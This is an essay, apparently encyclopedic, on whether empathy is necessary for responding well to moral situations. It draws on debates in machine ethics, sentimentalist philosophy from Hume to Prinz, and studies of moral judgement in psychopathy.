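# Is empathy needed to respond well to moral situations, and to which ones?

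## The claim and its terms

Empathy, in its loosest sense, is the capacity to know and share what someone else feels. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith had traced much of morality to fellow-feeling, which they called "sympathy". Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who favour reason over sentiment, have generally doubted this view, and the debate has recently revived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* lists admirers who consider empathy the sole foundation of moral judgment, and critics who think it mostly makes people partial.

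Machine ethics has given practical importance to the old dispute over whether morality depends on empathy. Researchers in the field try to build artificial moral agents, which are machines designed to take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Such machines may well feel nothing. If morality depends on empathy, they will go wrong, but will they go wrong in every situation or only in some, and if only in some, which ones?

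### Torrance's argument and the reply

In 2008 the cognitive scientist Steve Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, set out what he called the Organic view. It concerns artificial humanoids, meaning robots with human-like abilities that run on current kinds of computing technology. The argument against counting them as moral agents has three steps:

1. However clever such a machine becomes, it is unlikely to be sentient, that is, to have experiences that feel like something to it.
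2. A being without sentience cannot exercise "empathic rationality". It cannot bring a felt identification with other people's experiences into its reasoning about what to do.
3. Moral agency requires empathic rationality.

The third step is the contentious one. Torrance considers a machine that can tell which creatures have feelings, and therefore interests, and can work out how each available action would affect them. The only thing it cannot do is feel concern. That looks like a fair candidate for moral praise and blame. On the Organic view it isn't one, because its rationality is merely intellectual: to understand an experience truly, a being must be able to have experiences of that sort itself, and so the machine never really grasps what it does to anybody. (Torrance stops short of endorsing all this. The view may be wrong, he writes, but people in machine ethics should take it seriously.)

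Three years later, Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Stan Franklin (2011) answered Torrance in two sentences of *Consciousness and Ethics*, a paper mostly about the part that consciousness plays in making decisions. They say that an artificial agent that cannot feel pain or pleasure, or that lacks empathy, may fail to respond adequately to certain classes of moral challenge, but that not every moral challenge demands the capacity to empathise.

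Torrance asks who qualifies as a moral agent, while Wallach and his co-authors ask in reply how well an agent responds. The Organic view and the reply to it could therefore both be true, since a machine could respond well every time and still not be a moral agent in Torrance's view. He more or less says so elsewhere. In his 2005 paper *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, the owners of a ski resort let a computer system decide each day whether a ski run is safe to open. The system follows decision rules it does not understand, skiers' welfare depends on the result, and Torrance admits he is somewhat inclined to call the system accountable. By 2009, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, he was calling for a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral expectations about how robots behave, which would apply even if robots can never have genuine moral responsibilities.

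Later writers disagree about what moral agency requires. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, lists "empathy in action" among the things a machine needs to become a moral agent, along with a body, adaptive learning and an orientation toward the good. A Stellenbosch master's thesis, *Moral encounters of the artificial kind* (2019), rejects any requirement of inner experience, because nobody can check for it in other people either. Neither position settles how good a response can be without empathy, which is the question raised in the 2011 reply.

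Wallach and colleagues also commit themselves to very little in this reply. Let R(*c*) mean that an appropriate response to the moral challenge *c* requires empathy. Someone who thinks empathy is always a prerequisite asserts R(*c*) for every *c*. Wallach and colleagues deny this, so they hold that R(*c*) is false for at least one *c*. They say only "may" about all the other challenges. As it stands, their claim would be true if no moral challenge required empathy, and also if every challenge required it except deciding when to open a ski slope. They go further in their abstract, writing that "certainly special classes" of moral decision will require an ability to empathise with the suffering of others. That would rule out empathy never being required. They don't name a class in either place.

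The claim is also imprecise in referring to agents that cannot feel pain or pleasure "or" lack empathy, which are two different deficits. Torrance links them by arguing that a being with no feelings of its own can have none on anyone else's behalf, but a being might have plenty of feelings and no empathy, as many animals presumably do. An agent that has feelings but doesn't share those of others might therefore respond well to a situation that an agent with no feelings could not handle.

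### What counts as a moral challenge

The answer depends largely on how broadly "moral situation" is defined. Much moral philosophy reserves the term "moral decision" for intractable dilemmas, or for cases where someone sets self-interest aside for the good of others. Wallach and colleagues use a far broader definition: "Any choice influenced by consideration for their effects on others is a moral choice."

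That makes half of their claim easy to defend. If moral choices include whether to turn the music down after eleven, an agent without empathy can get some of them right by following a rule about noise. The other half, that such an agent may fail at certain classes of moral choice, needs more argument.

Read literally, the definition also implies that a landlord who evicts a family without giving them a thought has made no moral choice, because consideration for others did not influence him. This is a problem here because an agent that lacks empathy may be especially likely to be thoughtless in this way, and the definition would exclude its worst failures. A moral challenge is better defined as any situation in which a choice *should* take account of its effects on others or of what the chooser owes them, so the landlord faces one even if he doesn't notice it.

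Wallach and his co-authors roughly divide moral situations by the capabilities they require. They think moral conduct draws not only on reasoning but also on "suprarational" capabilities, which include emotions, sociability, empathy, consciousness, a grasp of what symbols mean, a body in an environment, and a theory of mind, which is the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and wishes. Agents that work within constrained domains face bounded moral demands and will not need all of these capabilities, "or perhaps any", while agents that deal with people in social settings will need an array of them. *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, an essay Wallach wrote for a wider audience in 2009, distinguishes simple applications, whose designers can foresee every situation and program a suitable response, from machines that will meet circumstances nobody anticipated. One of his examples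 is a robot nurse looking after a baby that starts to cry while soldiers search the house where its family and neighbours are hiding.

This list sorts machines by where they work, and it doesn't identify which situations call for empathy. (The scale in Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* also sorts machines, by their autonomy and their sensitivity to moral considerations.) A ticket inspector deals with people all day but mostly needs to know the rules. A morphine pump works in a very narrow domain, but everything it does affects how much pain somebody feels. Even in social settings, the list leaves open whether a machine needs empathy or only a good theory of mind.

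### What the word "empathy" covers

Psychologists have used the word "empathy" for many different things. Ezra Stotland, an early researcher, defined it in 1969 as an emotional reaction to the perception that someone else has or is about to have an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by this definition, a man who gloats over his rival's misery is empathising with him. Nobody can say whether morality needs empathy in a sense that includes gloating, so the concept has to be divided into narrower ones.

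*Affective empathy* is feeling something like what another person feels because that person feels it. For example, a listener feels embarrassed when a colleague loses his thread during a speech. She knows whose embarrassment it is, and her attention stays on him. Theorists disagree about how closely the two feelings must match. The psychologist Martin Hoffman would include sadness for a child who is playing happily, unaware that she is seriously ill. A stricter definition excludes this because the child isn't sad.

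*Emotional contagion* is more primitive. People in a panicking crowd start to panic, and a newborn cries when it hears another newborn cry. They catch the feeling without being aware that it came from someone else, and experience it as their own.

*Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily feeling it. Someone who learns that a neighbour has depression, and concludes from medical textbooks that the neighbour is probably sad, is using cognitive empathy and may feel nothing. Some philosophers find the label misleading because "empathy" suggests knowing what the feeling is like. Wallach and his co-authors use the term "deductive empathy" for what seems to be much the same thing, and add that silicon-based agents would never get beyond it if the Organic view is right.

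*Concern* is caring about another's welfare for that person's sake, whether or not one shares the feeling. It is also called sympathy, compassion (when the trouble is grave) or empathic concern. The last name has caused a lot of confusion. The psychologist Daniel Batson, known for his experiments on helping, uses "empathy" to mean concern, so a finding that links empathy to kindness may have nothing to do with sharing feelings. Prinz (2011), in *Is empathy necessary for morality*, rejects Batson's usage for this reason and takes empathy to be a vicarious emotion.

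The *capacity for pain and pleasure* is the ability to have experiences that feel bad or good to the one who has them. It includes much more than the ability to feel a burn. Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, gives everyday examples: the hum of a fan is mildly irritating, voices outside the window are mildly pleasant, and a plunge into cold sea water brings a mix of pleasant and unpleasant feelings that varies from person to person. Boredom, dread and grief also count.

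*Moral emotions* are emotions such as guilt, remorse, indignation and admiration, which respond to right and wrong. They don't require sharing anyone else's feeling. A woman can feel guilty for deceiving her brother while he, still unaware of it, feels fine.

In ordinary life, a person can have one of these capacities without another. A confidence trickster who accurately reads his victim's loneliness and exploits it has cognitive empathy without concern. A father who comforts a daughter frightened of a monster under the bed, but isn't frightened himself, has concern without affective empathy. Affective empathy can also displace concern. A visitor to a burns ward may share so much of the patients' distress that she thinks only of getting away. Psychologists would say that her empathy has turned into *personal distress*, a bad feeling about her own state. An infant feels pain long before it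 can work out what anyone else is feeling. A reader of the financial pages can be indignant about a fraud whose victims are so numerous and scattered that there is no particular person to empathise with.

Affective empathy requires sentience, because it means feeling something bad oneself when someone else suffers, and a being with no capacity for pain or pleasure, in the broad sense, cannot do that. So the second step of Torrance's argument, that a being without sentience has no empathy, is true more or less by definition if "empathy" means affective empathy. Whether it holds for cognitive empathy is an open and partly empirical question, since a system without sentience may or may not be good at working out what people feel. The step is hardest to assess for concern. Caring about someone, as people know it, usually involves some feeling, though not a copy of the other person's, and it is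 far from obvious whether a steady disposition to look after someone's interests would still be concern at all without any feeling.

At most important moments, the different parts of empathy occur together, which is one reason researchers were slow to separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone at the funeral of a friend's child. He catches the sadness in the room, imagines how the parents must feel, feels sorry for them, and is also rather upset at having to be there when he has pressing things to do.

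### People who lack some part of it

Better evidence than anecdotes comes from people in whom one part is weak or missing. Four conditions come up again and again.

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial conduct. People with psychopathy show reduced affective empathy and concern, but many can tell well enough what others think and want.

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and often involves intense interests and a strong preference for routine. Many autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others are thinking or feeling, but this does not mean they care less about others.

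Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is common among autistic people but distinct from autism, so researchers who compare autistic and non-autistic people without measuring alexithymia may attribute its effects to autism.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, never feel bodily pain. They don't know what a broken arm feels like, so they must understand other people's injuries without drawing on pain of their own.

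These people are very different from the machine in Torrance's argument because they still have feelings. Someone with congenital insensitivity to pain can be lonely, frightened or delighted, and someone with psychopathy still enjoys things and dislikes being in prison. Each condition removes only part of a person's capacity to feel, and often brings other differences, so anyone who reasons from these cases to artificial agents has to keep track of what remains.

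### The four tasks in a response

"Responding appropriately", like "empathy", needs a definition. An appropriate response meets the moral demands of the situation, which may concern the act, the reason for it, or the attitude the act conveys.

Another, better landlord has a tenant who has lost her job and missed the rent. To respond well, he has to *judge* what is right, including whether he may insist on the money, whether he ought to wait, and for how long. He has to *recognise* what she is going through, since a tenant with savings and a new job next month is in a different position from one who is skipping meals. He has to be *moved* to act on his judgment, because he could conclude that he ought to wait and still send the bailiffs. And he has to *express* the right attitude, because a letter that rightly gives her three more months to pay can still be cold and officious.

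A person can do any of these well and fail at the next. The landlord may see how desperate she is and judge that it is no business of his. He may judge correctly and do nothing. He may do everything correctly for the sake of his reputation, and then people will disagree about whether anything is missing.

Wallach and colleagues also list what an artificial moral agent must do beyond applying rules. It must recognise that it is in an ethically significant situation, be sensitive to the range of relevant considerations, tell essential from inessential information, decide whether it knows enough or should find out more, and judge the intentions of the people it deals with, all in the time available. The list is sensible for an engineer, but every item falls under judging or recognising, and none corresponds to being moved or to expressing an attitude. Perhaps engineers worry less about being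 moved because a machine ordinarily carries out an action once it has selected it. Omitting expression is stranger for agents meant for social life, and a lack of feeling might be expected to show in what they express.

Feelings do appear elsewhere in their design. In LIDA, the computational model of human cognition that Franklin and his colleagues developed, a strong constraint such as the one against killing gets its force from links to feelings like shame and fear, which aren't empathy. A LIDA agent that held back from killing out of shame would be relying on something close to a moral emotion, but it need not share anyone's pain. The same authors doubt that a representation of a feeling inside such a model would be as rich as a feeling in a body.

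### Necessary for whom?

People cannot do long division reliably after three nights without sleep, but division itself doesn't require sleep, since a pocket calculator can do it. Empathy might be related to morality in the same way, so that creatures built like us need it to respond well to moral situations even though responding well doesn't itself require it.

Empathy can therefore be necessary in two ways. It is *necessary in principle* for a response if no possible agent could respond appropriately without it. It is *necessary for humans* if people cannot respond appropriately without it, though another kind of agent might. Where empathy is not necessary, there must be a *substitute route*, another way to reach the same result, such as a rule, an inference, the testimony of the person affected, or a sense of duty.

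Necessity in principle and necessity for humans call for different evidence. If even one person who lacks affective empathy consistently deals well with a certain sort of situation over many years, then affective empathy is not necessary for it in either sense. If people who lack affective empathy deal with the situation badly, that supports necessity for humans, but only if nothing else about them explains the failure. This is hard to establish in psychopathy, which also involves shallow emotion of every kind and antisocial habits. Their failure is also very weak evidence about what a differently built agent could do.

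A claim that something is necessary in principle for a response must rest on an argument about what that response consists of. If a sincere thank-you consists partly in feeling grateful, then a being without feelings cannot give one, however polite it is. The Organic view rests on such an argument, about what it takes to understand an experience. Wallach and his co-authors never say which kind of necessity they mean. Their phrase "may fail" could mean that certain challenges cannot be met by any other route, or only that the machines of 2011 would have been bad at finding one.

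Showing that empathy *causes* good behaviour does not show that it is necessary in either sense. Batson's experiments are strong evidence that concern leads people to help others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that they do not show that empathy or sympathy is empirically necessary for moral agency. People may also help for other reasons.

### Six cases

Distinguishing several capacities, four tasks and two kinds of necessity turns the original question into dozens, many of them uninteresting. Concrete situations help to find the interesting ones. In each situation below, one can replace the person with an agent that lacks affective empathy, or concern, or any capacity to feel, and ask what, if anything, is lost.

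- **The budget.** A city official has to divide a fixed sum among several groups of claimants, all of them in need, none of whom she will ever meet.
- **The silent patient.** A doctor has to choose pain relief for a patient who cannot speak.
- **The stranger.** A man on his way to a job interview comes across a stranger in trouble, and stopping to help will probably cost him the job.
- **The named child.** A donor can pay for the treatment of one child, whose name and photograph she has in front of her, or spend the same money on saving many children of whom she knows only the number.
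- **The apology.** A man has passed on a secret that a friend told him in confidence, and now has to apologise to her.
- **The bereaved friend.** A woman goes to comfort a friend whose father died that week.

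## Judging right and wrong without empathy

Judging seems to depend on empathy less than any other part of a moral response. The city official with a fixed sum to divide can read the applications, compare the needs and settle on a division without any obvious need to share anyone's feelings. But according to one tradition in moral philosophy, she could not even think a division unfair if human beings did not catch one another's feelings.

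### Approval as a kind of sympathy

The classic argument that moral approval depends on sympathy comes from Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume thinks that to call a character trait virtuous is to feel a particular sort of pleasure when contemplating it. Traits such as justice and generosity mostly benefit strangers. But a stranger's pleasure can please us only through sympathy, so he concludes that our approval of these traits must come from sympathy.

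Hume uses "sympathy" to mean something close to affective empathy. An onlooker sees the signs of a passion in someone's face or voice and infers the passion, and that idea becomes so vivid that the onlooker feels the passion too. Seeing the causes of a passion can have the same effect. Hume expected that if he attended an operation, the laying out of the bandages and the heating of the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon began.

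Hume also raised an objection to his own theory that approval comes from sympathy. People sympathise more with acquaintances than strangers, and more with countrymen than foreigners, yet they approve equally of the same qualities "in China as in England". If approval came from sympathy, it ought to vary as sympathy does. Hume replied that we correct for distance, much as we don't judge a face less beautiful because it pleases us less from twenty paces. A man may love his diligent servant more than Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he doesn't conclude that the servant deserves more praise. He knows that Brutus would move him far more if he knew both men equally well.

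Hume admits that feelings often fail to follow the correction, and that people then correct only their language. Their verdict on Brutus then rests on knowing what they would feel, and a person can know such things about feelings she never has, just as a colour-blind man can learn from others which tomatoes are red. Hume could answer that if nobody had the sentiments, words like "laudable" and "odious" would mean nothing, as a wholly colour-blind species would have no word for red. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that the community that coins the words needs sympathy, not that each person who uses them does.

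In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith began from the feelings of the person who acts. We judge other people's feelings, in the words of one chapter title, "by their concord or dissonance with our own". To decide whether a man is right to be furious about an insult, an onlooker imagines being in his place and asks whether he would be just as furious. To decide whether an act deserves punishment, the onlooker asks whether he can share the resentment of the person who suffered it. People are poor judges of themselves, so to judge their own conduct they have to imagine an *impartial spectator*, a well-informed onlooker with no stake in the matter, and ask whether he could share their feelings. In Smith's account, sympathy responds more to a person's situation than to what the person feels. He notes that we pity the dead, although they feel nothing.

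The boldest modern version of this view comes from the American philosopher Michael Slote. When a woman helps a neighbour out of warm concern, an observer who catches some of that warmth is "warmed", and Slote holds that this feeling is the observer's approval of her. *"I Don't Want Your Compassion!"* (Camassa, 2019) quotes his account of disapproval, in which someone's cold-heartedness towards a third party leaves the observer "chilled". Hume says that sympathy produces approval, at least most of the time, whereas Slote says that approval consists of empathy. If Slote is right, empathy is necessary in principle for moral judgement, and no machine or person without it could approve of anything.

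### Prinz's argument

Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, agrees with Hume that moral judgements are feelings, and denies that the feelings have to be empathetic. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To judge an act wrong is to feel disapproval of it, and to judge it right is to feel approval.
2. Disapproval consists of anger, disgust, contempt or guilt, and approval of feelings such as admiration. None of these is a copy of what the agent feels, or of what the person affected feels.
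3. People can have these feelings about an act without first empathising with anybody.
4. Empathy sometimes alerts people to harms they would have missed, but they can learn of the same harms in other ways, and empathy is an unreliable guide to them.
5. So empathy is not a component of moral judgement, nor a necessary cause of it, nor a reliable guide to it.

The claim about what approval consists of depends on introspection. Suppose someone helps a stranger. The stranger feels grateful and indebted, while a third person who hears about it feels admiration but owes nothing. The helper probably acted out of kindness or pity, not admiration, and we think less of him if he was admiring himself. Similarly, the victim of a robbery may feel vulnerable and despairing, while an onlooker who condemns the robber feels angry with him.

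A defender of Hume could say that the onlooker has caught the victim's anger. Prinz replies that sometimes the victim isn't angry, because she hasn't noticed that her purse is gone, or because the sniper killed her before she knew anything about it. He adds that when she is angry, her anger is already a form of moral disapproval, so the onlooker's empathy depends on a moral judgement that the victim made without empathy.

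Smith's account handles the unnoticed theft better than Hume's, because Smith's spectator feels on the woman's behalf what her situation warrants, whatever she feels herself. But the spectator has to work out what that is, which is much closer to judging than to picking up someone else's feeling.

Prinz argues against Slote that if disapproval is a failure to empathise with the wrongdoer, then it doesn't consist of empathy. The failure isn't enough for disapproval, since people also fail to empathise with those whose tastes baffle them, without thinking them wicked. It isn't necessary either, since in Prinz's example a recovering paedophile may empathise with another paedophile and still condemn what he does. Slote can answer the first objection by saying that a chill is a feeling, not just the absence of one. It is harder to see how he could explain why the chill amounts to blame.

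Prinz then gives cases in which people condemn an act without first feeling empathy. A man whose bicycle has been stolen is outraged, and it makes little sense to say that he empathises with himself. Someone who hears the word "torture" or "fraud" disapproves at once, because he learned long ago to despise that type of act. People condemn Nero's crimes although his victims are too many and too distant to bring to mind, and they condemn tax evasion although its victims are hardly identifiable. They also disapprove of acts that seem to have no victim, such as consensual incest between adult siblings.

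These cases all show what Prinz needs them to show, that people *make* moral judgements without empathy, but some are better evidence than others that people can judge *well* without it. A critic could say that disgust at a harmless act is a prejudice, and that a moment's thought about the two people concerned would have corrected it. Tax evasion is a better example. It harms people, it is wrong partly for that reason, and one can see this without picturing anyone on a hospital waiting list.

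Prinz is more cautious about empathy as a source of knowledge. He grants that if he says something hurtful in conversation, his sensitivity to the other person's distress may make him realise it, but she could also tell him. He sees no reason in principle why anyone must feel distress to know that someone else feels it, since people attribute sonar to bats without simulating it. Her distress also wouldn't settle whether he had done wrong, because she may have taken offence at something he had every right to say. A cruel remark is wrong because of the hurt it causes, whether or not the person judging it shares that hurt.

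He adds that empathy favours people who are near and similar to us, which causes many practical problems. But this bias is weak evidence that empathy is unnecessary. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019), in *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?*, point out that an imperfect mechanism may still be indispensable. Eyewitnesses are unreliable too, but some crimes could never be solved without them. Anyone who argues that empathy is unnecessary has to show that alternatives, such as testimony, can replace it.

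### What the argument leaves standing

Prinz calls his position "antiempathic sentimentalism". He rejects empathy as the basis of moral judgement, but he thinks that to judge an act wrong is to feel a certain way about it. In his view, a being that never felt anger, guilt, disgust or admiration could label acts "wrong" but would not be making moral judgements.

So Prinz's argument defends only one of the two agents that Wallach and his co-authors mention. An agent with a full set of emotions, but no tendency to share other people's, could judge as well as anybody. The argument doesn't show that an agent with no feelings at all can make moral judgements, and anyone who says it can has to reject the first premise. Many philosophers do. Kantians think that moral judgement comes from reason, and many utilitarians think that to judge an act wrong is to believe that it does less good than some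 alternative. On either view, a machine's lack of anger wouldn't prevent it from making moral judgements. Experiments on empathy won't settle the dispute over the first premise, which is among the oldest in moral philosophy.

Whether the machine's verdicts count as "judgements" also matters less than one might expect. If it classifies every act correctly and behaves accordingly, the people affected by its decisions may have no complaint, unless the moral demand concerns the attitude behind the verdict.

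Prinz's argument counts somewhat less against concern than against empathy. People can feel concern for groups, and a friend can feel it for a drug addict who is momentarily euphoric. Prinz still denies that disapproval depends on concern, because people are often concerned for someone because they already think she has been wronged. But in the opening of his companion paper, he leaves open the possibility that concern is necessary for morality as a whole.

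### Is the target too narrow?

Isern-Mas and Gomila think Prinz wins his argument by defining its terms narrowly. He defines empathy as feeling what one takes another person to be feeling, which leaves out taking that person's perspective or having a friendly attitude towards them. He also claims to discuss moral competence but covers only the ability to make moral judgements, how people acquire it, and how it motivates them.

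Their example is a robot programmed with moral principles. They adapt it from the statue that the French philosopher Condillac imagined bringing to life one sense at a time. The robot applies its principles, reaches verdicts and acts on them, but to the robot these are just more rules. It lacks a sense that other people can make demands on it. They argue that such a robot also wouldn't know what to do in a situation its rules didn't cover, whereas someone who can tell how things are for the people involved could use that as a guide.

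Isern-Mas and Gomila then consider a harder case, a creature with all the human emotions but no empathy. Prinz thinks such a creature could judge right and wrong perfectly well. They doubt that it could even acquire guilt, because feeling guilty involves putting oneself in the place of the crying victim and seeing oneself as the cause. It might learn by trial and error to show fear when others show anger, but it could never ask whether their anger was justified, because that requires the ability to adopt their standpoint or an impartial one.

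This is a good argument, but it seems to show a need for cognitive empathy. To see whether a man's anger is justified, one has to understand what he believes happened and what he had a right to expect. The argument doesn't show that one must also become angry. Isern-Mas and Gomila come close to saying this when they remark that, if Prinz means only emotional contagion, his claim is one "that we would all probably agree with". Prinz's notion of empathy is a little wider than contagion, because he allows empathy to come about through imagination. Still, the two sides disagree much less once they use the same terms. Their remaining disagreement is about whether a being that never shares feelings can work out another person's standpoint, which is a question about recognition more than about judgement.

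### Learning right from wrong

Empathy could be necessary for learning to make moral judgements but not for making them as an adult, just as people may need to count on their fingers to learn arithmetic but can later multiply without doing so. Borg (2014), in *From ape empathy to human morality?*, stresses that a theory of this kind predicts nothing about any particular adult judgement. An adult who condemns tax fraud with no one in mind is therefore not a counterexample.

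The best-known account of the learning process comes from Martin Hoffman, who calls it *induction*. For example, a boy hits his sister. His father points out that she is crying, tells the boy that he caused it, and asks how he would feel if she hit him, rather than just forbidding hitting or sending him upstairs. The boy feels some of her distress and, because he knows he caused it, the distress becomes guilt. After enough of these scenes, just thinking about hitting her makes him feel guilty. Hoffman calls the resulting habits "guilt scripts".

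James Blair, a psychologist who works on psychopathy, proposed that children have an innate tendency to feel bad when they see another person in distress. This feeling acts as a *violence-inhibition mechanism*, automatically making the child stop what she is doing. Over time, he argued, she comes to associate the feeling with the kinds of act that cause distress, and those acts come to seem wrong in themselves. On this account, a child with a faulty mechanism would learn that teachers punish hitting, but she wouldn't understand what was bad about it apart from the punishment.

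Borg reports four doubts that Prinz has about this. It isn't clear that any such mechanism exists. Many moral rules, like the one against lying, have nothing to do with violence. Children can tell moral rules from conventions before they are three, but a 1979 experiment by Nancy Eisenberg-Berg seemed to show that empathy plays little part in their moral reasoning until high school. And in psychopathy, a wider emotional deficit could cause both the lack of empathy and the moral failings.

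Borg replies that the doubts about the mechanism and about lying apply only to Blair's version of the theory. Her criticism of Prinz's use of the 1979 experiment is more interesting. Eisenberg-Berg gave 125 schoolchildren four stories and asked what the characters should do. In one of them, a poor village with barely enough food for itself has to decide whether to feed a neighbouring village that has lost its crops in a flood. A seven-year-old has to take the perspective of a whole village before she can feel sorry for the other one, so it's no surprise if she doesn't sound empathetic. Even so, the second-graders often gave answers like "I'd help because he's hungry", which Eisenberg-Berg took as a primitive form of empathy. That interpretation is also questionable, because a child can recognise a need and think it a reason to help without feeling hungry or sad on anyone's behalf.

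Prinz's own account is that children learn to judge right and wrong through punishment and imitation. When parents scold a child, send her to her room or withdraw their affection, she feels frightened, sad or ashamed, and she comes to connect those feelings with what she did. She also copies the adults' outrage and later directs it at other children. Prinz observes that the victim is often forgotten as soon as the punishment begins. The account has the advantage of explaining psychopathy without appealing to empathy. People with psychopathy feel unusually little fear and sadness, so punishment doesn't teach them much.

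Camassa agrees with Prinz about adult judgement, but thinks that a child taught moral rules without being asked to consider other people would only partly understand them. Prinz's example is a man who eats the last cookie from a shared packet and feels guilty even though his friend is delighted. According to Prinz, the man only has to see his act as greedy to feel this guilt. But greed in this sense, Camassa says, means disregarding what other people might want. A child whose parents told him that taking the last cookie was greedy, but never got him to think about his friends, would regard the rule as a convention imposed from outside.

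Passos-Ferreira (2015), in *In defense of empathy*, makes the most careful case for empathy's role in moral development. She accepts that people with psychopathy feel too little fear, but argues that this leads to their moral deficit by limiting their empathy. On her account, someone who hardly feels fear can't share another person's fear, and so never learns what is wrong with causing it. She also doubts that imitation could teach the moral emotions. A baby can pick up fear from a face, but guilt and admiration have no such simple expression. To acquire them, a child has to grasp what they are about, which means imagining the situation as someone else sees it.

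The evidence from psychopathy can't settle the disagreement between Passos-Ferreira and Prinz, because both expect shallow fear, weak empathy and poor moral learning to occur together. Telling their views apart would require studying children who feel fear and sadness normally but don't share other people's feelings. Several philosophers have treated autistic people as such a group, but Passos-Ferreira cites evidence that many autistic people respond emotionally to other people's distress.

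She also limits her claim to human beings. She says that there could be moral systems without empathy, but that humans, given how their psychology works, need empathy to become moral agents. This thesis has no direct bearing on a machine, which needn't acquire its standards the way a child does. It is also compatible with an adult who had already learned to judge still judging well after losing her empathy.

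### Moral judgement in psychopathy

If moral judgement depended on affective empathy and concern, people with psychopathy should judge badly. For a long time, the main evidence that they do came from a task that measures whether people distinguish moral from conventional rules. The experimenter describes some acts that hurt someone, such as one child hitting another, and some that only break a rule, such as talking in class. She then asks whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people say hitting would still be wrong but talking wouldn't.

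In 1995 Blair gave this task to a small group of offenders with psychopathy. Passos-Ferreira reports that they tended to err by treating conventional violations like moral ones, and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining their answers. They were too strict about talking in class, which is odd because someone blind to morality might instead have called hitting a matter of convention. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, as prisoners hoping for release might.

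Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore changed the task in 2012. They told prisoners how many of the listed acts most people considered wrong regardless of any rule, and asked them to pick those acts out. Prisoners could no longer make a good impression by calling everything wrong. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, though some components of the score did. However, this version of the task comes close to testing whether prisoners know what other people think.

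Other studies use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by killing one. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser compared offenders with psychopathy, other offenders and healthy people, and found much the same pattern of answers in all three groups. They concluded that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care. The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because its sample was small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) reports that the correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers in the study was .02, from a sample of 32 men. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −.33 to .37.

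Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Most of the evidence came from sacrificial dilemmas, which supplied 17 of the 28 results. The other 11 came from tests based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which typically ask people to rank reasons for and against an act, for example stealing a drug to save a dying wife. (The moral/conventional task was not included.) Their main results were these:

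| What the studies measured | Correlation with psychopathy | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of task together | .14 | 95% confidence interval from .06 to .22 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | .16 | Statistically significant |
| Kohlberg-style reasoning | .10 | Not statistically significant |
| Published studies only | .18 | Statistically significant |
| Unpublished studies only | .03 | Not statistically significant |

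A correlation of .14 means that differences in psychopathy account for about 2 per cent of the differences in people's answers. Even that may be too high, given how little the unpublished studies found, although formal tests for publication bias were negative. On the other hand, results varied enormously between studies, and most participants were students or members of the public who rated their own traits in a questionnaire. Only a minority of the samples came from prisons or psychiatric institutions. Unusual answers also aren't necessarily mistaken. In the dilemmas, the researchers counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the sign of a deficit, but a utilitarian would consider it the right answer.

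In a separate analysis of 4,294 people, Marshall and colleagues looked at which considerations people say are relevant to right and wrong. Those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −.26) and to fairness (−.17). These correlations are still modest, but they suggest that psychopathy affects people's verdicts less than it affects how much harm seems to matter to them.

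Later reviewers disagree about whether people with psychopathic traits judge right and wrong differently. In 2020 Larsen and colleagues found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of deficits in moral judgement. But according to a passage reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2022), the only dilemma studies they considered were traditional ones. Those studies can't show whether someone who agrees to sacrifice one person for five wants to save more lives or just doesn't mind breaking the rule against killing. A newer method separates these motives by varying the consequences and the rules independently. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with that method, reports that people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral rules, while findings on their sensitivity to consequences are mixed. So their judgement probably does differ somewhat, at least on tasks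 designed to detect it, but the difference falls well short of an inability to tell right from wrong.

The difference may also be limited to certain topics. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked 40 people, mostly young adults from around Georgetown University, how acceptable it would be to say various things to another person. Some of the remarks would cause fear ("You better watch your back"), and others anger, disgust, sadness or happiness. People with more psychopathic traits found the frightening remarks more acceptable (a correlation of .35), but their psychopathy scores were not significantly related to how morally important they rated harm on a questionnaire (−.13). The two measures differ in many ways, so Cardinale and Marsh wrote new dilemmas that varied fear and physical harm independently. Again, psychopathy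 affected judgements about causing fear and hardly affected those about injury. This pattern makes sense if people can learn "don't injure anyone" as a rule but have to understand fear to see what is wrong with a threat. Cardinale and Marsh quote a sex offender with psychopathy who said of fear, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." However, their own samples were small and contained no offenders.

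### Knowing what others condemn

None of these tasks can show how a person arrived at his answer. Someone asked whether he may push a stranger in front of a trolley might say no because the thought horrifies him, or because he knows that people disapprove of it. Cardinale and Marsh note that knowing what people disapprove of would be enough to answer most of the questions in this literature. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which people with few psychopathic traits relied more on regions involved in emotion, while those with many such traits relied more on regions involved in deliberate reasoning, even where both groups gave similar answers.

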